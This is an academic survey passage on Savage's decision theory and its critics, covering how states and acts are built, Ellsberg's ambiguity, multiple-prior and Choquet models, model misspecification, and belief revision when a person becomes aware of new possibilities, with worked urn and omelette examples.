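Suppose a person has k options, each of which could have any of n outcomes. A state specifies an outcome for every option, so there are nᵏ states. An act assigns one of the n outcomes to every state, so there are n^(nᵏ) acts. In the example above, the urns are the options and the colours are the outcomes, which gives 2² = 4 states and 2⁴ = 16 acts.

| Options | Outcomes | States | Acts | Pairs of acts to compare | Pairs of real options |
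|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 120 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 256 | 32,640 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 19,683 | about 194 million | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | about 7.6 trillion | about 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 |

A person with three options, each with three possible outcomes, can rank the options with three comparisons. But completeness requires her to have preferences over about 3 × 10²⁵ pairs of acts, nearly all involving acts that nobody will ever offer her.

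She does not need to consider them one at a time. If she has a probability for each of the 27 states and a utility for each outcome, she can rank all the acts by expected utility. But she would then be using probabilities to work out her preferences, and Gilboa and colleagues think the attempt to derive beliefs from choices therefore fails.

Some of the constructed states may be impossible. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, rebuilds the omelette problem by pairing each result the cook could find if she broke the egg into the bowl with each result she could find if she broke it into the saucer. This gives four states, and in two of them the inspections disagree about the same egg. If she thinks inspection never fails, she can ignore those two and is left with Savage's "good" and "rotten". Karni adds that the cook, not the theorist, should judge whether inspection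 can fail.

An onlooker usually can't tell which states a person has in mind. The companion paper describes Mary, who leaves one job for another. Her states might have to specify her salary in a year's time, her future colleagues, and whether promotion depends on her effort in one job but not in the other. The onlooker sees a single choice and could fit many tables to it. Small differences between tables can matter, as Schipper (2016) shows with Ellsberg's single urn in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*. The usual choices violate P2, but maximize expected utility for someone who suspects that the urn contains one extra ball of an unannounced colour, with suitable prizes attached to it. So the claim that a rational person's choices satisfy the axioms for *some* list of states may have very little content.

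### Acts that contradict their states

Schipper also points out that some acts make no sense when we build states out of options and consequences. Suppose someone can own a firm or not, and either option might bring her $100 or nothing.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Do not own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

There are again 16 acts. One brings $100 in every state, which contradicts the definition of state 4, where neither option brings $100. An act avoids this kind of contradiction only if it brings $100 in state 1 and nothing in state 4, so only four of the 16 are coherent. The other twelve include both constant acts, on which Savage's theory relies.

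Schipper considers three remedies and finds none satisfactory. We could delete states 1 and 4, but then the person couldn't express the belief that both options might fail. We could keep all four states and delete the twelve incoherent acts. Every remaining act would then have the same consequence in state 1, and likewise in state 4, so an expected utility maximizer's choices could show only how likely she thinks state 2 is compared with state 3. Or we could keep the incoherent acts, as Savage did. When Aumann complained to him in 1971 about acts such as getting sunshine if it rains, Savage replied that he was "prepared to live with them until something better comes along".

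### Imagined choices and observable contingencies

Savage's defenders can reply that people often reason about choices they will never face, and that the theory requires only this kind of reasoning. Savage recommended asking what a person would do. Karni adds that we can often infer probabilities from real bets without using the strange acts. When two horses race, the states are the possible results and the bets pay money. Anyone can offer a ticket on either horse without imagining an act that makes the slower horse win.

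Karni also tries to make sense of a harder case from Aumann's letter. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he can bet $100 either on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He may prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks her chances are even, because the money would be worth little to him without her. Savage answered that he could imagine her dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health. Karni suggests that the man instead imagine she has a new treatment that is certain to save her, and ask whether he would then rather bet on the coin or on the success of the operation. The $100 is now worth the same to him whichever bet he wins, so his answer reveals his probability that the operation would succeed. But if she has the new treatment instead of the operation, nobody can settle the bet. Karni concedes that the man's preference is purely hypothetical and that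 this departs from the principle of inferring beliefs from observed choices.

The reply therefore helps someone check opinions she already has, but not form one where she has none. In the companion paper, Bob has to compare prizes that depend on whether there is a nuclear war in Asia within five years. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the only rational way for him to answer is to estimate the probability of war first. If he has no basis for an estimate, imagining more bets will not give him one.

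Gilboa and Schmeidler later separated two roles of states in Savage's theory. *States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) uses "state" only for a description that resolves all uncertainty. A contingency may leave some uncertainty unresolved, but an observer can, at least in principle, see how a person chooses between acts that depend on it. An earlier version, *States and Eventualities*, also requires that observing the person's preferences not affect which eventuality occurs.

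In a simple problem, such as betting on a horse race, the states and the contingencies are the same. In a harder problem, the analyst has to choose between them. For a president considering war, an election in a distant country could serve as a contingency, because people can bet on it and will see the result whether or not she attacks. But she could not learn from it how the war would go. A state would have to specify both how the war would go and what would happen if she kept the peace, and no one will ever observe both.

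## Replacing the single probability with a set or an interval

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, also described a problem in which nobody has to construct the states. One ball is drawn from an urn, and the states are its possible colours. In Binmore's version, the urn contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion. A person chooses among four bets.

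| Bet | Red (10 balls) | Black (0 to 20 balls) | White (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| Black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Red or white | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Black or white | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or white" than on "red or white". Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or white". No single probability distribution fits both choices. The first implies that P(red) > P(black). The second implies that P(black) + P(white) > P(red) + P(white), so P(black) > P(red). The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, P2. If the ball is white, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. Under P2, changing this shared payoff should not reverse the preference.

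Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* quotes Ellsberg's account of how colleagues responded to this conflict with Savage's axioms. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them "cheerfully", and others, including Savage, did so "sadly but persistently".

Ellsberg also warned against inferring a probability too quickly from indifference. Someone who likes a bet on black and a bet on white equally may think the colours equally likely, or may only have noticed that the two bets have the same worst result.

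Decision theorists use the word "ambiguity" for uncertainty that a person does not express as a single probability. Most theories of ambiguity weaken one of Savage's axioms and keep the rest. To compare them on this urn, let winning $100 have utility 1 and winning nothing have utility 0. A bet then has value p if the person finds it as good as a roulette wheel that pays $100 with probability p. Let b be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so that the probability of white is 2/3 − b.

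### The worst case over a set of priors

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced the single prior with a set of priors, C. The chooser works out an act's expected utility under each prior in the set and values the act at the lowest result:

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of E_p[u(f)]

where E_p is the average under the prior p. Suppose C contains every b from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is worth 1/3, because red has that probability under every prior. A bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. "Black or white" is worth 2/3, and "red or white" only 1/3, because there may be no white balls. This maxmin rule therefore gives the usual choices.

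The rule keeps completeness and transitivity but weakens independence, the Anscombe–Aumann counterpart of P2. This chooser is indifferent between betting on black and betting on white. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets she holds, her chance of winning is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The mixture is therefore worth 1/3, although each bet alone is worth nothing. Under independence, the mixture could be no better than either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the act mixed with each of the two being compared is constant, because mixing with a constant act provides no hedge. They add an axiom that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

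A chooser with this set would pay nothing for a bet on black, even though up to 20 of the 30 balls may be black. She need not be so pessimistic under the theory, because C need not contain every prior that the evidence allows. If she considers only values of b between 1/4 and 5/12, a bet on black is worth 1/4, and she still makes the usual choices.

### Weights that need not add up

Schmeidler's other theory, also from 1989, keeps one number per event but does not require the numbers to add up. He used a capacity ν, which gives the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1, and never gives an event less than any event it contains. In the urn, a person might give red 1/3, black 1/4, white 1/4, "black or white" 2/3, and "red or white" and "red or black" 7/12 each. Her numbers for black and white add up to 1/2, which is 1/6 less than her number for "black or white", and the difference represents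 her doubt about the proportion of black to white.

With more than two prizes, the order of the consequences matters. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the events on which an act brings its consequences, from the best, with utility u₁, to the worst, with utility uₙ. Then

V(f) = u₁·ν(E₁) + u₂·[ν(E₁ or E₂) − ν(E₁)] + … + uₙ·[1 − ν(E₁ or … or Eₙ₋₁)]

This is the Choquet integral. An act with utility 1 if the ball is black, 0.6 if it is white and 0 if it is red has the value 1/4 + 0.6 × (2/3 − 1/4) = 0.5. The maxmin rule with b between 1/4 and 5/12 also gives 0.5. The two rules agree because this capacity is supermodular, meaning that ν(A) + ν(B) is never greater than ν(A or B) + ν(A and B). Someone who likes ambiguity could instead give black and white 0.4 each, which the maxmin rule cannot reproduce.

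Schmeidler requires independence only among acts whose payoffs rank the states in the same order, so that none of them hedges another. A bet on black and a bet on white fail this condition, since one pays more if the ball is black and the other if it is white.

A set of priors can represent some opinions that a capacity cannot. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, argues that supermodular capacities cannot represent some common types of uncertainty. Suppose a person's only opinion about a race is that horse A is at least as likely to win as horse B. Every prior in her set then gives A at least as high a probability as B. But if we record only the lowest probability of each event, we keep only the constraint that B's probability is at most 1/2, which allows A a probability of 0 and B a probability of 0.4.

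The 1989 theories reduce to expected utility when the odds are known, so they exclude people who also make Allais's choices. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, give axioms for a Choquet theory without that restriction. Their chooser first uses her weights to turn a bet into a single list of chances, then judges the list as she would judge known odds. Her weight for an event is the roulette chance that she finds as good as a bet on the event.

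In one example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow, and a chooser gives blue a weight of 0.25 and yellow 0.28. If her utility equals the prize in dollars, a ticket that pays $6 on blue has a weighted value of $1.50, one that pays $5 on yellow $1.40, and one that pays $4 on red $1.33, so she prefers all three to a certain dollar. If her utility is the square root of the prize, the order reverses and the certain dollar comes first. She needs only two weights, whereas under the maxmin rule she has to consider all 61 possible mixtures of blue and yellow.

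### Binmore's interval

Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, derives an interval from the probabilities a person already has. An event's lower probability is that of the largest event inside it whose probability she knows, and its upper probability is that of the smallest such event that contains it. For black these are 0 and 2/3, since she knows the probability of "not red" but of nothing smaller that contains black. The value of a bet on E is then

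π(E) = (1 − α) × lower probability + α × upper probability

where α lies between 0 and 1. This is the Hurwicz criterion, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. A person who makes the usual choices has an α below 1/2, but Binmore argues that a rational person who uses the criterion must set α at exactly 1/2.

Binmore's argument compares two gambles that use fair coins. In the first, you win if the ball is black and one coin lands heads, or if the ball is not black and a second coin lands heads. In the second, you win if a third coin lands heads, whatever color the ball is. Binmore thinks a rational person must be indifferent between them, since a single coin toss decides the outcome in both. The second gamble is worth 1/2. The first has an interval of probabilities, because the result depends on the ball when only one of its two coins lands heads. The lower and upper probabilities are equally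 far from 1/2, so the gamble is worth 1/2 only if they are weighted equally.

With equal weights, a bet on black is worth 1/3 and a bet on "red or white" is worth 2/3, so Binmore's chooser is indifferent between the two bets in each of Ellsberg's pairs. But her numbers are not always probabilities. If the 20 other balls could be any of four colours, each of those colours would get 1/3, and adding red's 1/3 would bring the total to 5/3 instead of 1.

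Binmore's coin argument counts against combining the Hurwicz criterion with unequal weights, but it does not show that avoiding ambiguity is irrational. The first gamble wins with a chance of 1/2 under every value of b, so a maxmin chooser is also indifferent between the two gambles, yet she prefers red to black.

### A distribution over the priors

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005 that the chooser has a probability for each prior. Savage had dismissed that idea, because the average of the priors is again a single number. The 2005 theory avoids his objection by transforming each expected utility before averaging:

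V(f) = the average, over the priors p, weighted by μ(p), of φ(E_p[u(f)])

where μ is her distribution over the priors and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility. If φ flattens out as it rises, she dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from prior to prior.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the urn contains 0, 10 or 20 black balls, and that φ is the square root. A bet on black has an expected utility of 0, 1/3 or 2/3, and the average of the square roots is 0.465. Squaring this average gives 0.22, so she values the bet as much as a known 0.22 chance of winning. The next table compares the theories, with values expressed as known chances.

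| Bet | One prior, all colours equal | Maxmin, b from 0 to 2/3 | Choquet, black and white 1/4 each | Smooth, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Black or white | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Red or white | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

This smooth model keeps completeness and transitivity. A person who chooses according to it violates the sure-thing principle on bets about the ball because she treats doubt about the urn's contents separately from chance in the draw. But she still needs a precise probability for each possible composition of the urn. Someone who objected that nothing supports a precise probability of drawing black can object on the same grounds to a precise probability that the urn contains ten black balls.

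Experiments suggest that people avoid ambiguity less as they become better off. This may be because ambiguity bothers them less or because they judge the possible compositions of the urn differently. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, lets both φ and the probabilities vary with how well off a person is, and describes choices that distinguish the two effects. The trades she will accept between prizes on different colours, for a given composition, reveal her beliefs about the draw. The trades she will accept between prizes on different compositions reveal her weights on them and the curvature of φ. The method works only if each state specifies the contents of the urn as well as the ball drawn.

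### Giving up completeness

The economist Truman Bewley left independence alone and dropped completeness. In his theory,

f ≽ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in C

Whatever two acts have in common cancels out under each prior, so P2 still holds. But the chooser cannot rank red against black, because black is better if b is above 1/3 and worse if b is below it. She also cannot rank "black or white" against "red or white". The theory therefore permits both the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem and the opposite ones.

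Bewley added the rule that, in such cases, a person keeps the status quo unless another act is better under every prior. Suppose each extra dollar is worth the same to her and she already holds the ticket on black. That ticket may be worth as much as $66.67, and the ticket on red is worth $33.33, so she will switch only for a bonus of about $33. If she starts with the red ticket, she needs the same bonus to switch to black. She is not indifferent by Savage's test, because adding a penny to the other ticket would not make her switch in either case.

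Alon and Lehrer (2012) apply the same idea to likelihood. They give axioms under which a person considers A at least as likely as B exactly when every prior in some set gives A at least as high a probability as B. A key axiom is a cancellation condition, the kind that the five-state ordering of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg violates.

In 2011 Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper changed Bewley's rule so that f is at least as good as g if *some* prior, rather than every prior, favours f. This restores completeness but gives up transitivity. If b can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, a roulette ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning is at least as good as a bet on black, since b may be 0. The bet on black is at least as good as a ticket with a 0.5 chance, since b may be 0.6. Transitivity would then make the 0.1 ticket at least as good as the 0.5 ticket, which it is not.

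Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study what lies between these rules. They imagine several experts, each with a set of priors, and use two tests of whether f is at least as good as g. f passes the first test if all the priors of at least one expert favour it, and the second if every expert has at least one prior that favours it. Within this class of preferences, completeness corresponds to accepting f if it passes either test. A weakened transitivity, which forbids only reversals between constant acts like the two roulette tickets, corresponds to accepting f only if it passes both. A person who satisfies both axioms averages the margins from the two tests.

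Suppose one expert puts b between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0.25 and 0.5, and we compare a bet on black with a roulette ticket that wins with a chance of 0.3. Each expert has some priors that favour black and some that favour the ticket. A person who requires an option to pass only one test is indifferent, and a person who requires it to pass both cannot compare the two. On the first test, black falls short by 0.05, because the second expert's lowest figure is 0.25. On the second, it is ahead by 0.10, because the first expert's highest figure is 0.4. The average is +0.025, so a person who satisfies both axioms chooses black.

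Kopylov instead applies Savage's axioms, with some changes to P6, only to acts that depend on a chosen collection of "risky" events, and derives probabilities for those events alone. In Ellsberg's urn, red and "black or white" would be risky, and black would have no probability. The axioms then don't restrict choices that involve a bet on black, so the usual choices don't violate them, but the theory also doesn't help people decide whether to bet on black.

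The overlap of two risky events need not be risky. In one of Kopylov's examples, an urn holds 100 balls of four colours, and we know that 60 are blue or green and 60 are blue or yellow. Both of those events have a probability of 0.6, but their overlap, blue, has no known probability. Kopylov allows for this with a structure called a mosaic, in which the union of any two risky events must also be risky if they belong to a group of risky events that divides up all the states. The theorist can choose the collection of risky events from the announced odds or infer it from the person's preferences.

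### When every model may be wrong

A maxmin chooser may not know which prior is right, but she trusts that her set contains it. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) distinguishes this uncertainty from misspecification, the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. He compares the difference to Savage's distinction between the small world a person has described and the grand world she has not described.

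Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give axioms for choosing with that fear. Their chooser has a set Q of models that she can defend, as a policy maker might have several climate models. In the maxmin theorem the set of priors comes out of the person's preferences, whereas here Q is part of the problem. She also considers every other distribution over the same states, but adds a penalty that grows with its distance from Q:

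V(f) = the minimum, over all p, of { E_p[u(f)] + the minimum, over q in Q, of c(p, q) }

The penalty c(p, q) is zero only if p and q are the same. In the most tractable version, it is λR(p‖q), where λ is a positive number and R is relative entropy, the sum over the states of p(s) × log[p(s)/q(s)]. The smaller λ is, the more the decision maker fears that her models are wrong.

Suppose she has heard that the urn contains 10 red balls but fears that somebody miscounted. Every model in Q gives red a probability of 1/3. The table shows her evaluation of a bet on red at three possible probabilities, with λ = 1.

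| Probability of red | Expected utility | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.077 | 0.237 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.242 | 0.292 |

The lowest total is about 0.237, near the middle row. At smaller probabilities of red, the penalty rises faster than the expected utility falls. She would exchange a bet on red for a roulette ticket that wins with probability 0.24, because she trusts the wheel more than the count. The bet is worth 0.32 with λ = 10 and 0.04 with λ = 0.1. As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes maxmin over Q. On this account, then, a maxmin chooser does not know which of her models is right but does not fear that all of them are wrong.

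The axioms concern two preferences. The first, which is usually incomplete, covers the rankings the chooser can defend. She ranks f above g only if f does better, penalties included, starting from each model in Q. This is a version of Bewley's rule. The second preference determines what she chooses and must be complete. When the first does not rank an uncertain act above a certain consequence, she chooses the certain consequence, and this caution produces the minimum over Q.

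Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that their chooser satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of independence only if she trusts her models completely. With λ = 1, she is indifferent between the bet on red and a roulette ticket worth 0.237. If a coin toss halves her chance of the prize in both, the ticket is worth 0.118 and the bet is worth 0.141. She now prefers the bet because she has less to lose if the count is wrong, while the penalty for supposing it wrong is unchanged.

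The axioms do not determine how large λ should be. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if we allow for too many ways a model could be wrong, we may find little of value to say about the decision. The bet worth 0.04 illustrates this, since a person with a λ near zero would see almost no difference between betting on red and not betting.

Formenti applies the theory to repeated games whose players see only part of what their opponents do. In an ordinary mixed-strategy equilibrium, a player chooses at random between actions that are equally good given correct beliefs about her opponents. If she fears those beliefs are wrong, one of the actions may seem safer, and the equilibrium can break down.

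Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses the maxmin rule for a similar purpose. An ordinary Bayesian learner can go wrong if the true environment is not among her hypotheses, which is likely when the environment is more complicated than she is. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of possible environments. For example, the set might contain every environment that produces a sequence in which every second digit is zero, whatever the other digits are. The learner plans for the worst environment in the set, so she can use the pattern without assigning probabilities to the other digits.

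### The list of states remains

All these theories of choice start from a list of states. On this basis, Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, distinguish ambiguity, where people know the possible states but not their probabilities, from unawareness, where they only partly know the states. Even the chooser who fears that all her models are wrong considers only other distributions over the same states. With the entropy penalty, she also ignores any state that every model in Q rules out. If all her models give a green ball probability zero, she will pay nothing extra for a ticket that also wins on green. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues adopt this as an axiom. If they drop it, their formula still holds with a different penalty, but green must still be on the list.

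Binmore complains that theorists of multiple priors seldom mention Savage's restriction to small worlds. They assume that a fully informed person would have a utility function and a prior, so someone less informed can be ignorant only about which prior to use. Binmore sees no reason why someone who has not managed to make her judgements consistent should end up with anything as simple as a set of priors. He also thinks theorists change the axioms without saying which situations the new ones are for.

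The best reply is that not knowing the probabilities is a separate problem from not knowing the states, and arises even in small worlds. Binmore himself remarks that Ellsberg's urn is about as small as a world can get. The official with the vaccine could list the possible numbers of deaths without having a probability for any of them. A set of priors can also be useful to someone who has not finished adjusting her judgements. The cook whose first feeling about the egg was 0.7, and whose opinions about her neighbour implied 0.82, could keep every probability from 0.7 to 0.82, since the saucer is best throughout that range.

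This reply does not help when the list is incomplete, because nobody can assign even the interval from 0 to 1 to an event that nobody has described. Binmore's own rule has the same limit. He designed it for someone who notices new events because of a surprise, and it applies only after she has added them to her list.

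## Revising beliefs when new states are discovered

When a person thinks of a possibility that was missing from her list of states, she has to lower some of her existing probabilities to make room for it. Bayes' rule does not determine how she should do this, because it can remove states that new evidence rules out but cannot add a state or raise a probability of zero.

### Unawareness and low probability

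Being unaware of an event is different from thinking it unlikely. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, point out that the remark "x might or might not happen" contains no information, yet it can change the decision of somebody who had not thought of x, while it should change nothing for somebody who had considered x and given it probability zero. The difference matters for contracts because one reason to sign a short contract is that the near future is easier to foresee than the distant future. A firm that gave every unforeseen event probability zero would see no disadvantage in leaving those events out of a long contract, so it would miss this reason for preferring a short one.

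Economists usually represent a person's knowledge by dividing the states into groups. She can tell which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group it is. She knows an event has happened if it includes every state in that group. In this model, whenever she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it. This is reasonable for a basketball fan who missed the result of a game between Vancouver and Sacramento. But if it has never occurred to him that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, he does not know whether it will, and he does not know that he does not know.

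John Geanakoplos tried to represent unawareness without dividing the states into separate groups. In his example, a scientist has never considered that the ozone layer might be disintegrating. If it is, she finds out from an odd experimental result, and otherwise she notices nothing. Geanakoplos represented her ignorance when she notices nothing by saying that she considers both states possible, but one of them is the state she is supposed never to have thought of.

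Dekel and colleagues proved that the difficulty is general. They proposed three conditions for being unaware of an event E:

- Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of E in particular.

Suppose also that a person knows whatever is true in every state. Let U be the event that she is unaware of E, and suppose U has happened. By the first condition she is unaware of U, so by the second she does not know that she does not know U. But by the third condition she never knows U, so "she does not know U" is true in every state, and she must know it. This is a contradiction, so nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. Roughly, this is because the model uses the same states both as the theorist's descriptions of the world and as the person's own.

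Savage's theory has the same problem. Suppose an investor thinks only about whether it will rain, and can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. The investment will gain 10 if there is no revolution there and lose 100 if there is, but she has not considered the possibility of a revolution. "Rain" is not a state in Savage's sense, because it does not determine the outcome of investing. If we suppose she tacitly assumes there will be no revolution, she will often behave just like someone who gives revolution probability zero.

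### Reverse Bayesianism

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010, final version 2013), Karni and Vierø give the person a new list of states whenever she discovers something. As in the two-urn table, each state specifies a consequence for every act. If she starts with two acts and two consequences, discovering a third consequence adds five states to the original four. If she discovers a third act instead, each original state splits in two, according to which consequence the new act would have.

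She may also discover that an act she already knew about can lead to a consequence she already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but assigned no probability to the bowls causing the disease.

At each stage her preferences obey the Anscombe–Aumann axioms. Two further axioms connect her old preferences, ≽, with her new ones, ≽′, when she discovers a new consequence:

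- Invariant risk preferences: for any lotteries p and q over the old consequences, p ≽ q if and only if p ≽′ q.
- Awareness consistency: suppose f′ and g′ match f and g on the old states, and have the same consequences as each other in every new state. Then f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽′ g′.

Awareness consistency resembles the sure-thing principle, since a column in which two acts agree does not affect how she ranks them. Karni and Vierø prove that if P is her old probability and P′ her new one, then for any two old states s and t with positive probability,

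P′(s) / P′(t) = P(s) / P(t)

Suppose the cook thinks the sixth egg is good with probability 0.6 and rotten with probability 0.4, and then realizes that it might be hard-boiled. If she gives the new state a probability of 0.25, the old ones fall to 0.45 and 0.30, still in a ratio of 3 to 2. A hard-boiled egg would do no harm in the bowl or the saucer, and she could eat it beside a five-egg omelette. We can therefore give both acts a utility of 8 in the new state.

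| Act | Good | Rotten | Hard-boiled | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 10 | 0 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Saucer | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7.8 | 7.85 |

The saucer's lead shrinks from 1.8 to 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35, but it cannot change sign. The proof uses the same reasoning. The new state adds the same amount to the expected utility of both acts, so the new probabilities of the old states must rank every such pair of acts as the old probabilities did. Because Anscombe and Aumann's probabilities are unique, the new probabilities of the old states must be the old ones multiplied by a common factor. If the cook later learns that the egg is not hard-boiled, Bayes' rule takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism".

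The axioms do not determine the 0.25. The cook could equally give the new state 0.05 and the old ones 0.57 and 0.38, or the new state 0.9 and the old ones 0.06 and 0.04. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine the prior either. Savage derived the prior from a person's preferences among acts, and we can derive the cook's new probability from her preferences once she has the longer list of states. This is a fair answer to a theorist who wants to describe the cook, but it doesn't help the cook, who has only just thought of hard-boiled eggs and may have no basis for those preferences.

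In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Karni and Vierø show that the ratio rule holds without expected utility, as long as weaker axioms give the person probabilities. They have also extended the theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine.

### Savage's theorem with a changing list

Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, does not use the known lotteries and lets both the states and the consequences change. In Dietrich's example, a planner is choosing where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The planner may have overlooked tsunamis, or may have thought of "a tsunami" without considering whether it would come from the east or the west. People can also overlook consequences or fail to distinguish between them.

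At each stage of awareness the person has a list of states, a finite list of consequences, and preferences over all the functions from the one to the other. Six axioms hold if and only if she maximizes expected utility at every stage and revises her numbers between stages by three rules:

- The utilities of consequences that stay on the list can change only in their zero and unit. A consequence that was halfway in value between two others stays halfway.
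- The probabilities of events that stay on the list all change by the same factor.
- Enough events, comparable to tosses of a coin with known odds, have probabilities that never change.

If the decision maker's awareness never changes, the axioms and theorem reduce to Savage's. But a stage can have finitely many states, which Savage's theory does not allow.

When someone divides an old state, Dietrich's rule for probabilities is weaker than Karni and Vierø's. Their theory requires the parts to keep the old state's total probability relative to the other old states. Dietrich's does not, because it treats the undivided state and the collection of its parts as different events in the person's mind. Suppose an official gives war between two countries a probability of 0.4, sanctions 0.2 and peace 0.4. She then realizes that a war would have to begin with one country attacking the other, and she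 thinks each attack very unlikely, with a probability of 0.05. War now has a total probability of 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 is divided between sanctions and peace in their old ratio, as 0.3 and 0.6. This is a realistic description of how people think, and the official's second opinion may well be better. Savage would probably have said that she had found an inconsistency and corrected it.

Dietrich's theorem still requires complete preferences at every stage, including just after a surprise, when a person is least likely to have them.

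### Binmore's rule for the moment after a surprise

Binmore designed his interval for the moment when new states are discovered. In his example, a blind anthropologist from Mars sits at a roulette table in Monte Carlo. She hears chips change hands only after the croupier announces "low" (1 to 18) or "high" (19 to 36), and eventually gives each a probability of 1/2. Then a new player begins to bet on odd and even, and the anthropologist realizes that these matter too.

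She keeps the probabilities of 1/2 for "low" and 1/2 for "high", and uses them to find lower and upper values for the events she has just noticed. The lower value of "odd and low" is 0, because the only old event inside it is the impossible one. Its upper value is 1/2, because the smallest old event that contains it is "low". For "odd", the lower and upper values are 0 and 1.

In the one-urn problem, Binmore treats "red" and "not red" as the old events. White then has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 2/3, the same as black. If the two values get equal weight, a bet on white is worth their average, 1/3.

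Bets with other prizes need a longer formula. If the best prize has utility 1 and the worst 0, a bet that brings the Martian utility x on odd and y on even is worth

α(x + y) + (1 − 2α)xy

where α is again the weight on the upper value. When α is 1/2, this is the ordinary average of x and y. Binmore calls this "expectant utility" because he regards it as a stopgap until the person knows more.

In his 2017 article, Binmore finds a geometric mean of the two values more attractive, because it includes some aversion to ambiguity and Bayes' rule can still be used to update them. But the geometric mean of 0 and 2/3 is 0, so a ticket on white would be worthless, as would a ticket on any other new event whose lower value is 0.

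Binmore's rule works when a discovery divides the old events more finely, but not when it adds an event outside them all. A roulette wheel also has a zero, which is neither low nor high. Binmore sets it aside by noting that bets on low and high stay on the table when it comes up. If the Martian heard the croupier call "zero" for the first time, she could not keep low and high at 1/2 each and still give zero a positive probability. The ratio rule would let her lower both equally, and if she knew the wheel had 37 equal slots, she would arrive at 18/37 for low, 18/37 for high and 1/37 for zero.

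Under either rule, a discovery alone cannot reverse a person's opinion about which of two old states is more likely. Yet Binmore argued against using Bayes' rule in large worlds because a surprise can reasonably cause such a reversal. He can reconcile this argument with his own rule by treating the rule as temporary, for use until the person has had time to reconsider. Defenders of the ratio rule present it as a lasting requirement, so they need to show that discovering a new state is not itself evidence about the old ones.

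### Discoveries that are also evidence

Philosophers have extended the ratio rule from complete states to propositions in general. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not always require following this wider rule. In their example, someone knows that a cinema will show a French or German film tonight, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy. Then she realizes that it could be a drama. If she thought a German film was twice as likely as a French one, the rule requires her to keep thinking so.

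That no longer seems right if she believes that any drama this cinema shows will be French. Suppose she gives dramas a probability of 0.4. The thrillers and comedies then share the remaining 0.6 in their old ratio, with 0.2 going to the French ones and 0.4 to the German ones. French films now have a total of 0.6 and German films 0.4, so the order has reversed. But the ratio between the probabilities of a French thriller and a German thriller has not changed, so this case counts against the rule for propositions but not against Karni and Vierø's rule for states.

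According to Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), Steele and Stefánsson respond by restricting the rule to pairs of old propositions that meet one of two conditions. Either the new possibility excludes both propositions, or supposing it true would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Mahtani argues that no restriction of this kind can work, and gives two cases that have the same form but need different answers.

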